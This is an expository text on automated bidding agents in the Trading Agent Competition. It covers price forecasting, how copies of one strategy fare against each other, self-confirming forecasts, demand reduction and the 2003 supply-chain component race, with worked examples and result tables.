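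### Bidding from a range of possible prices

ATTac-2001 shared little with its predecessor except the method for finding the best set of trips at given prices. Peter Stone, Robert Schapire and three colleagues describe the program in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*. They wanted it to estimate both the likely price of a good and how uncertain that price was.

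To forecast a room's closing price, the program used the time left, the current or final price of every room, the flight prices and, in the semi-finals and final, the names of the agents in the game. It had learned from earlier games how these facts related to the eventual rise in price. For each of 50 thresholds, it estimated the chance that the price would rise by at least that much. If the chance is 60% for a rise of $50 or more and 52% for $60 or more, there is an 8% chance that the rise falls in between. Such differences give a probability for each range of prices. The program made its estimates with boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules. Here it combined 300, each of which compared one fact with one cut-off.

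Each minute, the program took every open hotel auction in turn and assumed that auction would close next. It drew a random set of closing prices for the other rooms and worked out the best profit it could make with the room being auctioned and without it. It repeated this for as many random sets as time allowed, then bid the average difference between the two profits.

The designers illustrate the rule with a buyer who values a camera alone at $50, a flash alone at $10 and the two together at $100. The buyer has to decide what to bid for the flash while the camera's price is uncertain.

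| Camera price | Chance | Best profit with the flash | Best profit without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 25% | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| $70 | 50% | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| $95 | 25% | $10 | $0 | $10 |

These profits leave out the price of the flash. When the camera costs $40, a buyer with the flash also buys the camera and makes 100 − 40 = $60, while a buyer without the flash makes 50 − 40 = $10, so the flash adds $50. At $95, neither buyer buys the camera, and the flash is worth only $10. The bid is therefore 0.25 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = $30, regardless of the flash's likely price.

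A simpler agent could plan with the camera's average price, $68.75, and would bid $31.25. In the laboratory, a version of ATTac-2001 that used average prices beat the version that drew samples by 44 points a game over 622 games, which surprised the designers. The designers suggest that the program had time for too few samples, or that sampling overestimates how well the agent will do because it assumes the agent will know all the prices before it makes any later choice.

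That is one of five assumptions behind the method. The others are that closing prices are partly predictable, that the agent can compute its best purchases for a given set of prices, that it can change its bids until an auction closes, and that its own bids have no appreciable effect on the economy. The designers concede that not all of these are strictly true. The last, called the price-taker assumption, may not hold when the agent competes against copies of itself.

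### What copies do to the camera's price

The same example shows how the losses arise. Suppose ten copies of this buyer compete for six flashes and then six cameras, with each item sold at the sixth-highest bid. All ten bid $30 for a flash, so flashes close at $30. The six winners now value a camera at $100 − $10 = $90 and bid that much. The four losers bid $50, so cameras close at $90. Each winner therefore pays $30 + $90 = $120 for goods worth $100.

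Every copy acted on a forecast that the camera would probably cost $70 or less. That forecast could have been accurate for a lone buyer among strangers, but here the camera became expensive because the copies themselves had bought flashes. If they learn to expect a camera price of $90, the flash is worth only $10 to them, so they bid $10 and break even. How a bidder fares among its copies can therefore depend on whether it keeps learning.

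ATTac-2001 partly allowed for its own effect on prices. Eight agents were competing for 16 rooms, so the designers treated two rooms as one agent's fair share and applied the forecast price to those. For each room beyond two, the program multiplied the price of every room by 1.35, a figure estimated from the spacing of bids in several hundred games. If the forecast was $100, the program priced two rooms at $100 each, three at $135 each and four at about $182 each. Aster, the third-placed agent of 2000, had made a similar correction.

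But the correction assumes that the other seven agents don't change their bids. If all eight copies bid for one more room, they add eight high bids to the auction, and by the same formula the price rises by a factor of 1.35⁸, or about 11. The designers fitted the formula only to bids near the sixteenth, so 11 isn't a reliable estimate. It does show that a correction for one agent's purchases accounts for little of the price increase when all eight agents bid for more rooms.

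### One agent of each design among seven of the other

To see how each design does when many copies of it compete, ATTac-2001's designers built EarlyBidder, a version of their own program that behaved like livingagents. It planned using average prices from past games, bought its flights as soon as it saw the first quotes, bid $1,001 for every room in its plan and never revised a bid. They ran two experiments, one with seven EarlyBidders and one ATTac-2001, the other with the numbers reversed.

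In the table, trip value is what an agent's clients gained from their trips, and net spending is that value minus the score.

| Field | Agent | Score | Trip value | Net spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven EarlyBidders, one ATTac-2001 (27 games) | ATTac-2001 | 2,431 | 8,909 | 6,478 |
| | EarlyBidder | −4,880 | 9,870 | 14,750 |
| Seven ATTac-2001s, one EarlyBidder (197 games) | EarlyBidder | 2,869 | 10,079 | 7,210 |
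| | ATTac-2001, flight setting 2 | 2,614 | 9,671 | 7,057 |
| | ATTac-2001, flight setting 3 | 2,570 | 9,641 | 7,071 |
| | ATTac-2001, flight setting 4 | 2,494 | 9,613 | 7,119 |

The seven EarlyBidders gave their clients better trips than ATTac-2001 did. Their trip value of 9,870 is only about 200 below the lone EarlyBidder's in the other field, so they can't have missed many of the rooms they wanted. They did badly because they paid too much. If each bought 16 flights at about $325, it spent $5,200 on flights and about $9,500 on everything else, enough for nine or ten rooms at $1,001. All seven planned with the same average prices, so they bid for the same rooms and drove many of them to $1,001.

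ATTac-2001 avoided most of these rooms. Its clients' trips were worth nearly 1,000 points less in total, but it spent over 8,000 less. This experiment was short, but the gap of 7,311 points between the two agents' scores far exceeds the margins the designers give, which are 464 points either way for ATTac-2001 and 337 for EarlyBidder.

When the numbers are reversed, no agent loses heavily. The ATTac-2001 agents all average about 2,500 or more, and the designers conclude that having many copies "does not cause them to suffer". Several features of the design should help. Until an agent has bought its flights, losing a room usually means switching to a slightly worse trip, so the room's marginal value, and therefore the bid, is moderate. Hotel auctions close one at a time, which lets the copies see where demand is high and move elsewhere. The copies don't all move together, because their clients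 differ and each copy draws its own random prices.

"Does not suffer" is a generous reading. ATTac-2001 scored 3,622 in the tournament final, over 1,000 points more than it earned among its own near-copies, although it averaged only 2,686 in that year's seeding round. Its score among near-copies was close to the 2,431 it earned among seven reckless EarlyBidders. Scores from different fields are not strictly comparable, but ATTac-2001 does not appear to do especially well in a market full of its copies.

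### How one design invades the other

The lone EarlyBidder earned 255 points more than the best of the seven ATTac-2001 agents and 291 more than the average of all seven. It therefore invaded the group, meaning that a single agent of another design did better than the copies around it. EarlyBidder spent slightly more than they did, but its trips were worth at least 400 points more. It bought only what its plan needed, whereas ATTac-2001 sometimes bought rooms or flights as insurance and then had no client who could use them.

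ATTac-2001 invades a field of EarlyBidders far more easily, with a lead of over 7,000. Each design therefore does better when it is rare, so neither can take over the market without giving the other an advantage. Wellman and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of agent have a natural equilibrium, but they did not know where it lay. It probably involves only two or three fixed planners among the eight agents, since three high bidders were enough to make hotel prices spike in the tests of ATTac-2000.

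Neither experiment had eight agents of one design, so the evidence doesn't show whether an ATTac-2001 surrounded by seven others would score higher by becoming an EarlyBidder. That would require comparing the EarlyBidder's 2,869 with what an eighth ATTac-2001 would have earned in its place. If the EarlyBidder's arrival lowered the other agents' scores, its lead over them is larger than the gain from switching strategies.

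The seven agents were not exact copies either. When estimating the cost of delaying a flight purchase, three looked two minutes ahead, three looked three minutes ahead, and one looked four. Looking further ahead makes delay seem more expensive, so an agent that does so buys sooner. The agents that bought latest did best, which suggests that seven agents with the shortest setting would have scored a little higher. The designers varied the setting to compare flight strategies, but small differences like these can also keep agents from all doing the same thing at once.

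A more serious limit is that the agents did not learn during the test. Their forecasts came from the 2001 tournament, where ATTac-2001 faced varied rivals. The designers suspected that retraining would have improved ATTac-2001's scores, perhaps enough to stop EarlyBidder from invading.

Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much retraining might help. One ATTac-2001 and one EarlyBidder competed with six agents that used other forecasting methods. With forecasts learned from the tournament, EarlyBidder led ATTac-2001 by about 112 points. After the agents had retrained every six hours on games from the experiment, ATTac-2001 was 5 points ahead. The same shift of about 118 points would have cut EarlyBidder's lead over the seven near-copies by less than half. The comparison is limited, though, because a market of seven near-copies differs more from the tournament than the mixed field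 did. The agents had more to learn, and they would all have been changing the market while they learned it.

Retraining can also go wrong in practice. In 2002 ATTac-2001 had the best official score in the seeding round with its old forecasts, then retrained for the semi-finals and came sixth out of eight. In 2003 it won the competition with the forecasts from 2001. The organisers' team later analysed the poor 2002 result and identified a bug as the most likely cause.

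### Why the designers called it a parasite

The designers describe the fixed-plan strategy as "a parasite, in a manner of speaking", because it relies on other agents to keep prices steady. When a room starts to look expensive, closed-loop agents switch to other rooms, which stops its price from climbing further. This flexibility costs them money, because they buy some flights later, at higher prices, and some goods that they never use. A fixed planner avoids these expenses and still gets its rooms at the steadier prices.

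The strategy's success therefore depends on the accuracy of its initial forecast. If closing prices hardly vary, a plan based on last week's averages will be close to the best one, and watching the auctions adds little. If prices vary a lot, a fixed planner will sometimes pay $1,001 for a room that a more flexible agent would have given up. Each additional fixed planner makes prices less steady, because it replaces an agent that would have adjusted its bids, so the strategy loses the steady prices it needs as more agents adopt it.

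*Decision-Theoretic Bidding* compares livingagents with the program that won an earlier contest, the Santa Fe Double Auction Tournament. That program waited while other traders found a stable price, then bid at the last minute. Although livingagents bid first rather than last, it also relied on its rivals to find prices. A market made up entirely of copies of either program would have no traders to do this.

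"Free rider" might be a better name than "parasite", which implies harm to the host. The experiments included no run without an EarlyBidder, so they don't show whether a single EarlyBidder makes the other seven agents worse off.

### Buying early without ruining the market

Ioannis Vetsikas and Bart Selman, who built the third-placed agent of 2001, thought that livingagents had profited from its rivals' caution. In *WhiteBear* (Vetsikas and Selman, 2002), they predicted that livingagents would "probably be penalized quite severely" against more aggressive rivals. They tested this with versions of their own agent. Some bought all their flights at the start and bid high for rooms, while others delayed buying some flights and bid more moderately.

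With two early buyers in a field of eight, the early buyers scored about the same as the others, 1,517 to 1,540. With four, the early buyers scored 1,308 and the others 1,403. With six, the early buyers scored 1,224 and the others 1,586. This decline is in the same direction as the EarlyBidder result, but the early buyers still made a profit when they were in the majority.

In their later study, Vetsikas and Selman noticed that these early buyers had been choosing trips with little information, because hotel prices had barely begun to move. When they gave all the agents average prices from past games to plan with at the start, the harm disappeared. Each test included two agents of an intermediate design and varied the other six. Six agents that delayed some flights averaged about 1,920, while six early buyers averaged about 2,375. The market as a whole did better when most agents bought their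 flights immediately.

The way the agents bid for rooms probably explains more than their use of average past prices, since EarlyBidder used those prices too and lost nearly 5,000 points a game. WhiteBear's early buyers committed to flights but kept revising their hotel bids, and raised them only gradually towards the full marginal value. Even at their highest, they bid the marginal value divided by the square root of the number of rooms a trip still lacked. For a client who still needed four rooms to complete a trip worth 1,000, WhiteBear would bid at most $500 a room, while EarlyBidder bid $1,001. WhiteBear's early buyers also ruled out plans that needed many rooms on the same night, and the historical prices led them to plan slightly shorter stays.

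The 2002 final also suggests this. According to Vetsikas and Selman, most finalists bought all their flights at the start and bid more aggressively than the year before, but they also adapted to prices and planned for somewhat fewer rooms. The market did not collapse, and WhiteBear won with 3,556 points.

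## Price forecasts that stay true when every bidder uses them

EarlyBidder lost nearly 5,000 points a game among its own copies because it planned with average prices from games in which few agents behaved as it did. A designer who expects an agent to meet its own copies can instead look for a forecast that stays correct when every agent uses it to bid. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed this idea for a type of sale that is simpler than the travel game but has some of the same difficulties.

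### Two goods and two straightforward bidders

A simultaneous ascending auction sells several goods in separate auctions at the same time. Bidding goes in rounds, and a new bid must beat the highest bid so far on that good by at least one unit. When a round passes without a new bid on any good, all the auctions close and the highest bidder on each good pays what they bid. The US government began selling radio spectrum this way in the mid-1990s.

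The simplest strategy is straightforward bidding. In each round, the agent works out which set of goods would be most profitable at current prices, then makes the lowest allowed bid on those it isn't already winning. This suits a bidder that wants only one good, because it can switch to whichever good is now the best value whenever a rival outbids it.

A bidder that needs several goods can lose money. *Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* gives an example with two goods. Agent A wants one good and values either at 20. Agent B needs both and values the pair at 30, but a single good at nothing. Both run the same straightforward program. Suppose B is winning the first good at 15 and the second at 14. A bids 15 for the second. B would now have to pay 15 + 16 = 31 for the pair, so it stops bidding and the auctions close. A gains 5, while B pays 15 for a good it can't use.

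This is the exposure problem that the travel agents faced with stays of several nights. If B had kept bidding until A gave up, it would have paid 41 for the pair and lost 11 instead of 15. Not bidding at all would have been better still, but to know that, B needed a forecast that the two prices would total at least 30.

*Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (Osepayshvili, Wellman and colleagues, 2005) describes agents that plan with forecast prices instead of current ones. The forecast gives a probability for each possible closing price, and the agent rules out prices the bidding has already passed. For a good it isn't winning, the agent counts the full expected closing price. For a good it is winning, it multiplies that price by the chance of being outbid, because otherwise it has already committed the money.

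### A forecast as a fixed point

Let *F* be a forecast, and let *T*(*F*) be the distribution of closing prices that results when every agent bids on *F*, taken over all the clients the agents might have. The forecast is self-confirming if

*T*(*F*) = *F*

*F* is a fixed point of *T*. If the forecast is a single number for each good, the same definition applies to average closing prices.

The search for a self-confirming forecast starts from any guess, such as zero for every price. The designer simulates many games among copies that all bid on the guess, with new clients each time, and records the closing prices. These become the next forecast, and the process repeats until the old and new forecasts agree. If the forecasts swing back and forth, the designer can damp them by moving only part of the way each time:

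new *F* = *κT*(*F*) + (1 − *κ*)*F*

where *κ* is a fraction between 0 and 1.

The toy market of two hotels has no self-confirming forecast, because its identical clients all go to whichever hotel looks better. It gains one if each client's bonus for the Grand is a private number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, instead of 100 for everyone. A room at the Inn still makes a trip worth 1,000. An agent then sends its client to the Grand if the bonus exceeds the forecast price gap, which is the Grand's forecast price minus the Inn's.

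If the agents forecast a price of zero for both hotels, all eight clients go to the Grand, which closes at 1,067 on average. Without damping, the whole group then switches back and forth between the hotels as before. The table shows the results with *κ* = 0.1.

| Updates made | Forecast gap | Chance that a client goes to the Grand | Average gap that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,067 |
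| 1 | 107 | 47% | −75 |
| 2 | 89 | 56% | 177 |
| 3 | 97 | 51% | 54 |
| 4 | 93 | 54% | 114 |
| Limit | 94 | 53% | 94 |

The agents' forecasts converge to about 206 for the Grand and 111 for the Inn, which are also the average prices that result. The steps have to be small because, near the fixed point, an error of one point in the forecast gap moves the resulting gap about 14 points the other way. With a step size *κ* above roughly 0.13, the swings would never die out.

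The forecast is now correct, but prices still spike in about 30% of rounds, almost exactly as often as when the agents tossed coins. The private bonuses now vary the agents' choices, as the coin tosses did. A self-confirming forecast keeps the agents from all moving together, but they still can't use it to work out which goods the others have chosen in a particular round.

### When the search fails

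The two-good example shows that a self-confirming forecast need not exist. If both agents forecast 15 for each good, B sees no profit in paying 30 for the pair and stays out. A then gets a good for 1, so the forecast was far too high. If they forecast prices near zero, B bids and prices rise to about 15.

No prices clear this market either, meaning that none match demand to supply. If the two prices total less than 30, B wants both goods, but the cheaper one costs less than 15, so A wants it too. If they total more than 30, B wants neither and A takes only one. The other good then goes unsold at a positive price or, if it is free, A would prefer it to the one it took. If they total exactly 30, B may buy the pair, which creates the first conflict, or buy nothing, which creates the second.

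Osepayshvili and colleagues ran their search on this example anyway. The search cycled among a few forecasts for 100 iterations, and the program then returned the average of the last ten. Agents that used this average to bid generally lost money whatever their rivals did.

Uncertainty about the bidders' values helps forecasts settle, as it did with the hotels. *Bidding Strategies* reports four markets in which the values vary at random but no single draw has market-clearing prices. Forecasts of average prices settled within ten iterations in three of them and came close in the fourth. When forecasts kept oscillating, restarting from their average often stopped the oscillation at once. Forecasts of whole price distributions settled less reliably, and in the markets with two goods they kept oscillating.

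In the markets with five goods, the search did find a self-confirming distribution, but it was an odd one: the first good costs 1 and the others cost nothing. Winning one of the others requires a bid of at least 1, and the forecast assigns zero probability to prices that high. The program then treats all higher prices as equally likely, so the agents that need all five goods expect to pay a lot and never bid. Their absence keeps the prices at 1 and zero, which confirms the forecast. These agents were right to stay out, because they could not have bought the set at a profit. But a self-confirming forecast only has to match the prices that actually occur, and it can do so because the agents are too pessimistic to test any others.

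### Five copies and 52 possible invaders

Osepayshvili and colleagues tested the idea on a scheduling problem in which five agents compete for five time slots on one machine. Each agent has a job that needs one to five slots. The job is worth up to 50, and its value stays the same or falls if it finishes later. An agent that wins too few slots earns nothing from them, so the exposure problem is severe.

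The search simulated a million games per iteration and compared successive forecasts by the largest difference in the probability that a price falls below any given level. After six iterations this difference was only 0.007. Average prices ranged from 10.8 for the first slot to 1.0 for the last. In 21 other versions of the problem, with different numbers of agents and slots, the search took at most 11 iterations.

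The self-confirming bidder then faced 52 rival strategies, including straightforward bidding and many that forecast prices in other ways. Some rivals were "sunk-aware", which means they discounted the price of goods they were already winning, as B should have done in the two-good example. Five agents can combine the 53 strategies in over four million ways, far too many to simulate. But checking whether five copies of one strategy are in equilibrium only requires simulating the five copies together, then replacing one copy with each of the 52 alternatives in turn.

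None of the 52 outsiders earned more than the copies' average of 4.51, so the self-confirming bidders were in equilibrium, at least among the strategies tested. (The experiments with ATTac-2001 couldn't show this because none had a full set of copies.) The researchers also simulated almost 5,000 other combinations, about 0.1% of the total, and found no other equilibrium.

The result was almost as good in 16 other versions of the scheduling problem. All copies were in exact equilibrium in six, and the best outsider gained less than 2% in nine others. In the remaining version, which had eight agents and seven slots, an outsider gained about 5%. Each of these later tests covered at most 26 alternatives, so a cleverer outsider might do better. The copies' designers also knew how the jobs and values were drawn and could simulate the market exactly, an advantage real bidders may lack.

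In larger games, even a small share of the strategy combinations can be too many to simulate. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) studied the eight-agent travel game in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*. With 35 strategies, the game had 118 million combinations, and each took about two hours to simulate. They proposed making the agents choose strategies in pairs, which leaves 73,815 combinations. The method works if an agent's score changes smoothly with the number of rivals that use each strategy. It could miss a sudden price spike when a third high bidder arrives.

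### Walverine's forecasts without past games

The Michigan team entered the 2002 travel competition with an agent that computed its price forecasts from the rules. They named it Walverine after the university's wolverine mascot and Léon Walras, a 19th-century economist who studied how interacting markets reach prices at which supply equals demand.

As Cheng, Leung and colleagues (2003) explain in *Walverine*, the agent knew its own eight clients but not the other 56. It did know how the game drew their preferences. For any set of hotel prices, it could therefore work out how many rooms the 56 would want on average at each hotel on each night, assuming that each client took the best trip at those prices. It then searched for prices at which total demand matched the 16 rooms available:

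new price = old price + *α* × (rooms wanted − 16)

If the clients want 20 rooms and *α* is 2, the price rises by 8. Because a client's choice depends on the price of every room, the agent adjusted all eight prices together 300 times, reducing *α* as it went. Greenwald and colleagues later used a simpler procedure for RoxyBot-06 that only raised prices. This procedure always stops, because demand eventually falls below supply, and it doesn't need a carefully chosen starting point or a shrinking *α*.

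If every agent takes Walverine's forecast prices as given and chooses its best trips, demand roughly equals supply on average, so the forecasts are similar to self-confirming ones. But actual demand varies from game to game, and a few extra bids can make prices spike. In the semi-finals and final of 2002, second-night rooms at the cheaper hotel closed at an average of $85 but a median of $48. For the first night, the average was $68 and the median only $9.

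*Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) compared the agents' opening forecasts over those 60 games. It measured how much value an average client would lose if an agent chose the client's trip using the forecast instead of the actual closing prices, so lower figures are better.

| Forecast | Average loss per client |
|---|---|
| Walverine | 38.0 |
| Walverine without knowledge of its own clients | 38.6 |
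| Walverine without current flight prices | 47.9 |
| Walverine without either | 49.1 |

Only ATTac's machine-learned forecasts from 2001 did as well as Walverine's, and they needed records of past games. Most of Walverine's advantage came from taking flight prices into account. Cheap flights on a given day attract clients, who then need rooms. Agents that used the same historical averages in every game missed this effect.

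Walverine forecast prices better than WhiteBear but finished fifth of the eight finalists, while WhiteBear won using fixed historical averages. Across all agents, forecast accuracy explained at most 12% of the variation in scores.

Wellman and colleagues also ran three series of games in which every agent was a version of Walverine. Each one-point reduction in the loss per client came with a gain of 9 to 12 points in the agent's score, slightly more than the eight points expected with eight clients. The average loss per client was 59.5 and 70.4 in two of the series, far above the tournament's 38.0, but 32.2 in the third. The designers changed the agent between series, so one can't tell from these figures whether playing against copies made the forecasts worse.

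Walverine relied only partly on its forecasts. When it chose trips, it allowed for a small chance that one of the rooms would turn out very expensive, which made it prefer shorter stays. In tests this hedge improved its score by about 300 points a game.

### A correct average can still mislead

Self-confirming bidders no longer misjudge average prices, but they still assume, as price-takers, that their own bids don't affect prices. In the revised hotel market, the Grand's average price of 206 includes the rounds in which a given agent went to the Inn. When the agent goes to the Grand, its own bid is sometimes the sixth, which sets off a spike. The chance of a spike is 18% overall but 27% in the rounds when that agent goes. It therefore faces average prices of about 300 at the Grand and 180 at the Inn, compared with forecasts of 206 and 111.

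The error is larger at the Grand, so an agent that allowed for its own arrival would choose the Inn a little more often. Clients with bonuses between 94 and about 122 would be better off at the Inn, so the copies are not in equilibrium even though the forecast is true.

Correcting this brings little gain. A lone agent that changed only its choice of hotel would earn less than two extra points a round, and its average profit is already over 400 after paying 400 for the flight. If all eight agents made the correction, the bonus at which clients switch to the Grand would settle near 96 instead of 94. This fits the scheduling experiments, in which outsiders gained little or nothing.

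In some auctions, agents can avoid the problem completely by forecasting the highest bid anyone else will make for each good, instead of the closing price. Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012) had agents do this in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, which studied several goods sold at once by sealed bids, where the highest bidder for each good pays the second-highest bid. The highest rival bid determines both whether an agent wins and what it pays, and the agent cannot influence it because nobody sees the bids until the sale is over.

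They proved that if the bidders draw their values independently, and each bids optimally on a correct forecast of its rivals' highest bids, the bidders are in equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium consists of optimal bids on correct forecasts, or random mixtures of such bids. This guarantee doesn't extend to ascending auctions, where rivals see and respond to each other's bids. In the two-good example, A's last bid made B give up, a response that a fixed price forecast can't describe.

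The theorem requires optimal bids, which are hard to compute when goods depend on one another. A method called LocalBid starts with rough bids and improves them one good at a time, setting each bid to the good's expected marginal value given the agent's chances of winning the others. In one test market, it earned 98.8% of the best possible expected profit. Averaging marginal values over random price draws, much as ATTac-2001 did, earned 66.1%.

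Wellman and colleagues compared 29 to 34 strategies in each of five markets, three with scheduling problems and two with identical goods. In each market, they found one equilibrium where all agents use the same strategy or the same random mixture of strategies. LocalBid with self-confirming forecasts was the main strategy in four of these equilibria and came close in the fifth. Eleven of the twelve best strategies used forecasts of rivals' bids instead of closing prices, as the theory would suggest. The search covered between 0.03% and about 10% of the possible strategy combinations in each market, so there may be other equilibria.

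### Asking for less to pay less

An agent that buys several units of the same good affects its own prices more seriously. Suppose two copies compete for three identical rooms in a single auction. Each values a first room at 100 and a second at 80, and the price rises until the two want no more than three rooms in total. If both ask for two, the price climbs to 80, and one of them then gives up its second room. Each copy makes 20. A forecast of 80 would have been right, and an agent that treated this price as fixed would see nothing to improve.

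But if one copy asks for only one room from the start, the price stays at zero, and that copy makes 100 while the other makes 180. Because this demand reduction helps the rival even more, each copy would prefer the other to do it. If both ask for only one room, the third room goes unsold, and either could have taken it for nothing. Demand reduction can therefore create another anti-coordination problem.

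Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) show in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* that this incentive generally causes some units to go to bidders who value them less than others do, whether winners pay a uniform price or their own bids. This happens because bidders shade their offers by different amounts for different units.

Walverine included such a correction in its hotel bids. Suppose it is winning two rooms at $100 and values a third at $150, but bidding for the third would raise the price of all three to $130. It would gain $20 on the third room but pay $60 more for the first two, so the bid would leave it $40 worse off. Walverine estimated the distribution of other agents' bids and chose the offer with the best expected result after this extra cost. When Cheng and colleagues replayed 256 hotel closings from the 2002 final, these bids did better than bidding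 each room's full marginal value, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Bidding Strategies* provides a clearer test, with five agents and five identical goods, where each extra unit is worth less to an agent than the last. The demand-reducing agents added a fixed amount to the price of their second unit, twice that amount to the price of their third, and so on. A second agent design made self-confirming forecasts that accounted for its own effect on prices by forecasting a separate price for each number of units it might try to buy.

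| Strategy used by all five agents | Average profit | Most that a lone outsider could gain | Share of possible value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward bidding | 34.3 | 1.45 | 100% |
| Demand reduction, 16 per extra unit | 45.8 | 0.001 | 98.55% |
| Self-confirming forecasts of own effect | 52.1 | 2.86 | 93.75% |

With a fixed amount of 16, no tested alternative could gain more than a trivial sum. The forecasters earned more as a group, but a single agent that reduced its demand less than they did could raise its profit by 5.5%.

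Wellman and his co-authors suggest that the forecasters held back too much because they assumed an agent would stick to the number of units it had chosen. An agent could reconsider every round, so each decision affected the final price less than the forecast implied. Among copies this mistake was profitable, because it worked as tacit collusion and kept prices low for all of them. The researchers found the simple rule's amount of 16 by trying many values in this one market, so an agent facing other goods or a different number of rivals would probably need a different amount.

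## Manufacturers that all bought their components on the first day

A demand-reducing bidder had little to gain by asking for more on its own. In 2003 the Trading Agent Competition added a game in which agents had a much stronger incentive to buy more. Six software agents acted as manufacturers that bought components and sold computers, and each could gain by ordering most of its components on the first day. When most of them did so, each could lose millions of dollars.

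### Why components were cheapest at the start

Each game covered 220 simulated days. The agents bought processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembled them into 16 models of computer and sold these to customers. To buy components, an agent asked a supplier for a quantity by a certain date. The supplier replied with an offer, which the agent accepted or declined the next day. An agent's score was its total profit, and any stock left at the end added nothing to it.

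A supplier could make about 500 units a day of each component it sold. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, give the rule that set its price for delivery in *i* days:

price = *b* − 0.5*b* × *K* / (500*i*)

Here *b* is the component's base price and *K* is the supplier's free capacity up to the delivery date. On the first day all capacity is free, so *K* equals 500*i* and the price is half of *b*, the lowest it could ever be. If the base price is $100 and the delivery date is 30 days away, the supplier has time to make 15,000 units and the first buyer pays $50 a unit. If earlier orders have taken 9,000 units, *K* is 6,000 and the next buyer pays $80.

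The most each customer would pay for a computer was between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of its components. If that base price was $2,000, an agent that bought the components on the first day spent $1,000 and could hope to sell the computer for at least $1,500. An agent that bought them when suppliers were nearly full spent close to $2,000, which was more than many customers would pay.

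Buying everything on the first day was risky because nobody yet knew how many computers customers would want. Customers made an average of 196 requests per day across all games, but demand drifted within a game and often stayed near one extreme. An agent that had bought components for the whole year could not cut back when demand was low. Like the $400 flights in the toy hotel market, the components were already paid for, so their cost should not affect later decisions. An agent that had paid $1,000 for a computer's parts lost $700 if it sold the computer for $300, but lost the full $1,000 if it didn't sell it at all. Agents with too much stock therefore undercut one another.

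Each bulk order also made the next one more attractive, because it used up capacity and raised the price of what was left. Estelle and colleagues expected agents to respond by asking for larger and larger amounts, until they were ordering everything they might use all year. Large orders also left some agents with plenty of one component and none of another that they needed to build a computer.

### How the race developed

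Twenty agents entered in 2003. TacTex, designed by David Pardoe and Peter Stone, was the first to order aggressively, according to Estelle and colleagues. In its first qualifying game it requested 8,000 units of every component from every supplier, enough for 32,000 computers. It averaged $33.65 million in the qualifying round, more than twice the score of the next agent.

By the second seeding round, most agents had begun ordering heavily on the first day, including all nine that placed above Deep Maize, the University of Michigan's entry. Deep Maize's designers had noticed this opportunity when they read the rules, but held back at first because they didn't want to encourage the practice. They had built Deep Maize to forecast demand and adjust its purchases through the year, which was of little use once all the agents had bought their components in advance.

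In the second semi-final, Deep Maize tried to block the other agents' orders. On the first day, it asked every supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30. No supplier could make that many in time, so each offered whatever it could deliver by then or, as an alternative, the full 85,000 by about day 172. Each supplier reserved capacity for both offers until Deep Maize replied the next day, so it could offer other agents very little. Deep Maize then accepted the smaller delivery and declined the larger one.

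The tactic was partly self-interested, because the smaller delivery could be as many as 14,000 units at first-day prices. But suppliers gave lower priority to agents that declined their offers, and because they handled requests in random order, they processed some rival orders before the blocking request.

The table shows the average number of units of each component that agents ordered from each supplier at the start of a game, and the average profit per agent.

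| Round | Deep Maize | Units ordered at the start | Average profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-final 1, heat 1 | Absent | 59,390 | 2.97 |
| Semi-final 1, heat 2 | Present, not blocking | 46,989 | −3.05 |
| Semi-final 2, heat 1 | Blocking | 27,377 | 7.02 |
| Semi-final 2, heat 2 | Absent | 70,744 | −17.51 |
| Final | Blocking | 27,172 | 4.05 |

In the unblocked heat of the second semi-final, agents ordered almost two-thirds of everything the suppliers could make in a year, and lost heavily. During the blocked heat, someone complained in the competition's chatroom that they couldn't get hard disks. Deep Maize finished second in the final, behind RedAgent, which had adapted by buying components throughout the game.

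These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because much else varied between heats. In the first semi-final, for example, the heat with more early orders was also the more profitable one. Across the semi-finals and final, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million in games with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million in games without it, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. After Estelle and colleagues corrected for differences in demand, the averages were a profit of $5.20 million with blocking and a loss of $1.41 million without it. Blocking helped when demand was low but hurt in the games with the highest demand, where a large stock of cheap components would have been useful.

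### From simulated games to a payoff table

The tournament could not show whether ordering early was a mistake or a sensible response to what the others were doing. To find out, the Michigan team used empirical game-theoretic analysis, the method used in the earlier tests of self-confirming bidders. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes it as a way to apply game theory to markets that a computer can simulate but that are too complicated to write down as equations.

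The researcher chooses a few strategies, simulates games with different mixes of them, and records the average profit of each strategy in each mix. The results form a payoff table for a much smaller game, in which each agent's only decision is which strategy to use. The researcher then looks for mixes in which no agent would gain by switching. If someone thinks of a promising new strategy, they can add it to the table and repeat the process.

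In this invented example, four manufacturers each either order in bulk on the first day or wait. They are interchangeable, so only the number of early buyers matters, which gives five possible mixes, from none to all four. Profits are in millions of dollars.

| Early buyers | Profit of each early buyer | Profit of each agent that waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | −10 |
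| 4 | −11 | – |

If all four agents wait, each makes 8, but any one of them could make 13 by ordering early. When there is one early buyer, a waiting agent makes 2 and could make 5 by also ordering early. When there are two, a waiting agent could reduce its loss from 4 to 3 by doing the same. When there are three, the last agent does better to wait, because ordering early would increase its loss from 10 to 11. None of the three early buyers would gain by waiting, since its loss would rise from 3 to 4. Three early buyers and one waiting agent is therefore an equilibrium, and the only one in which no agent chooses at random.

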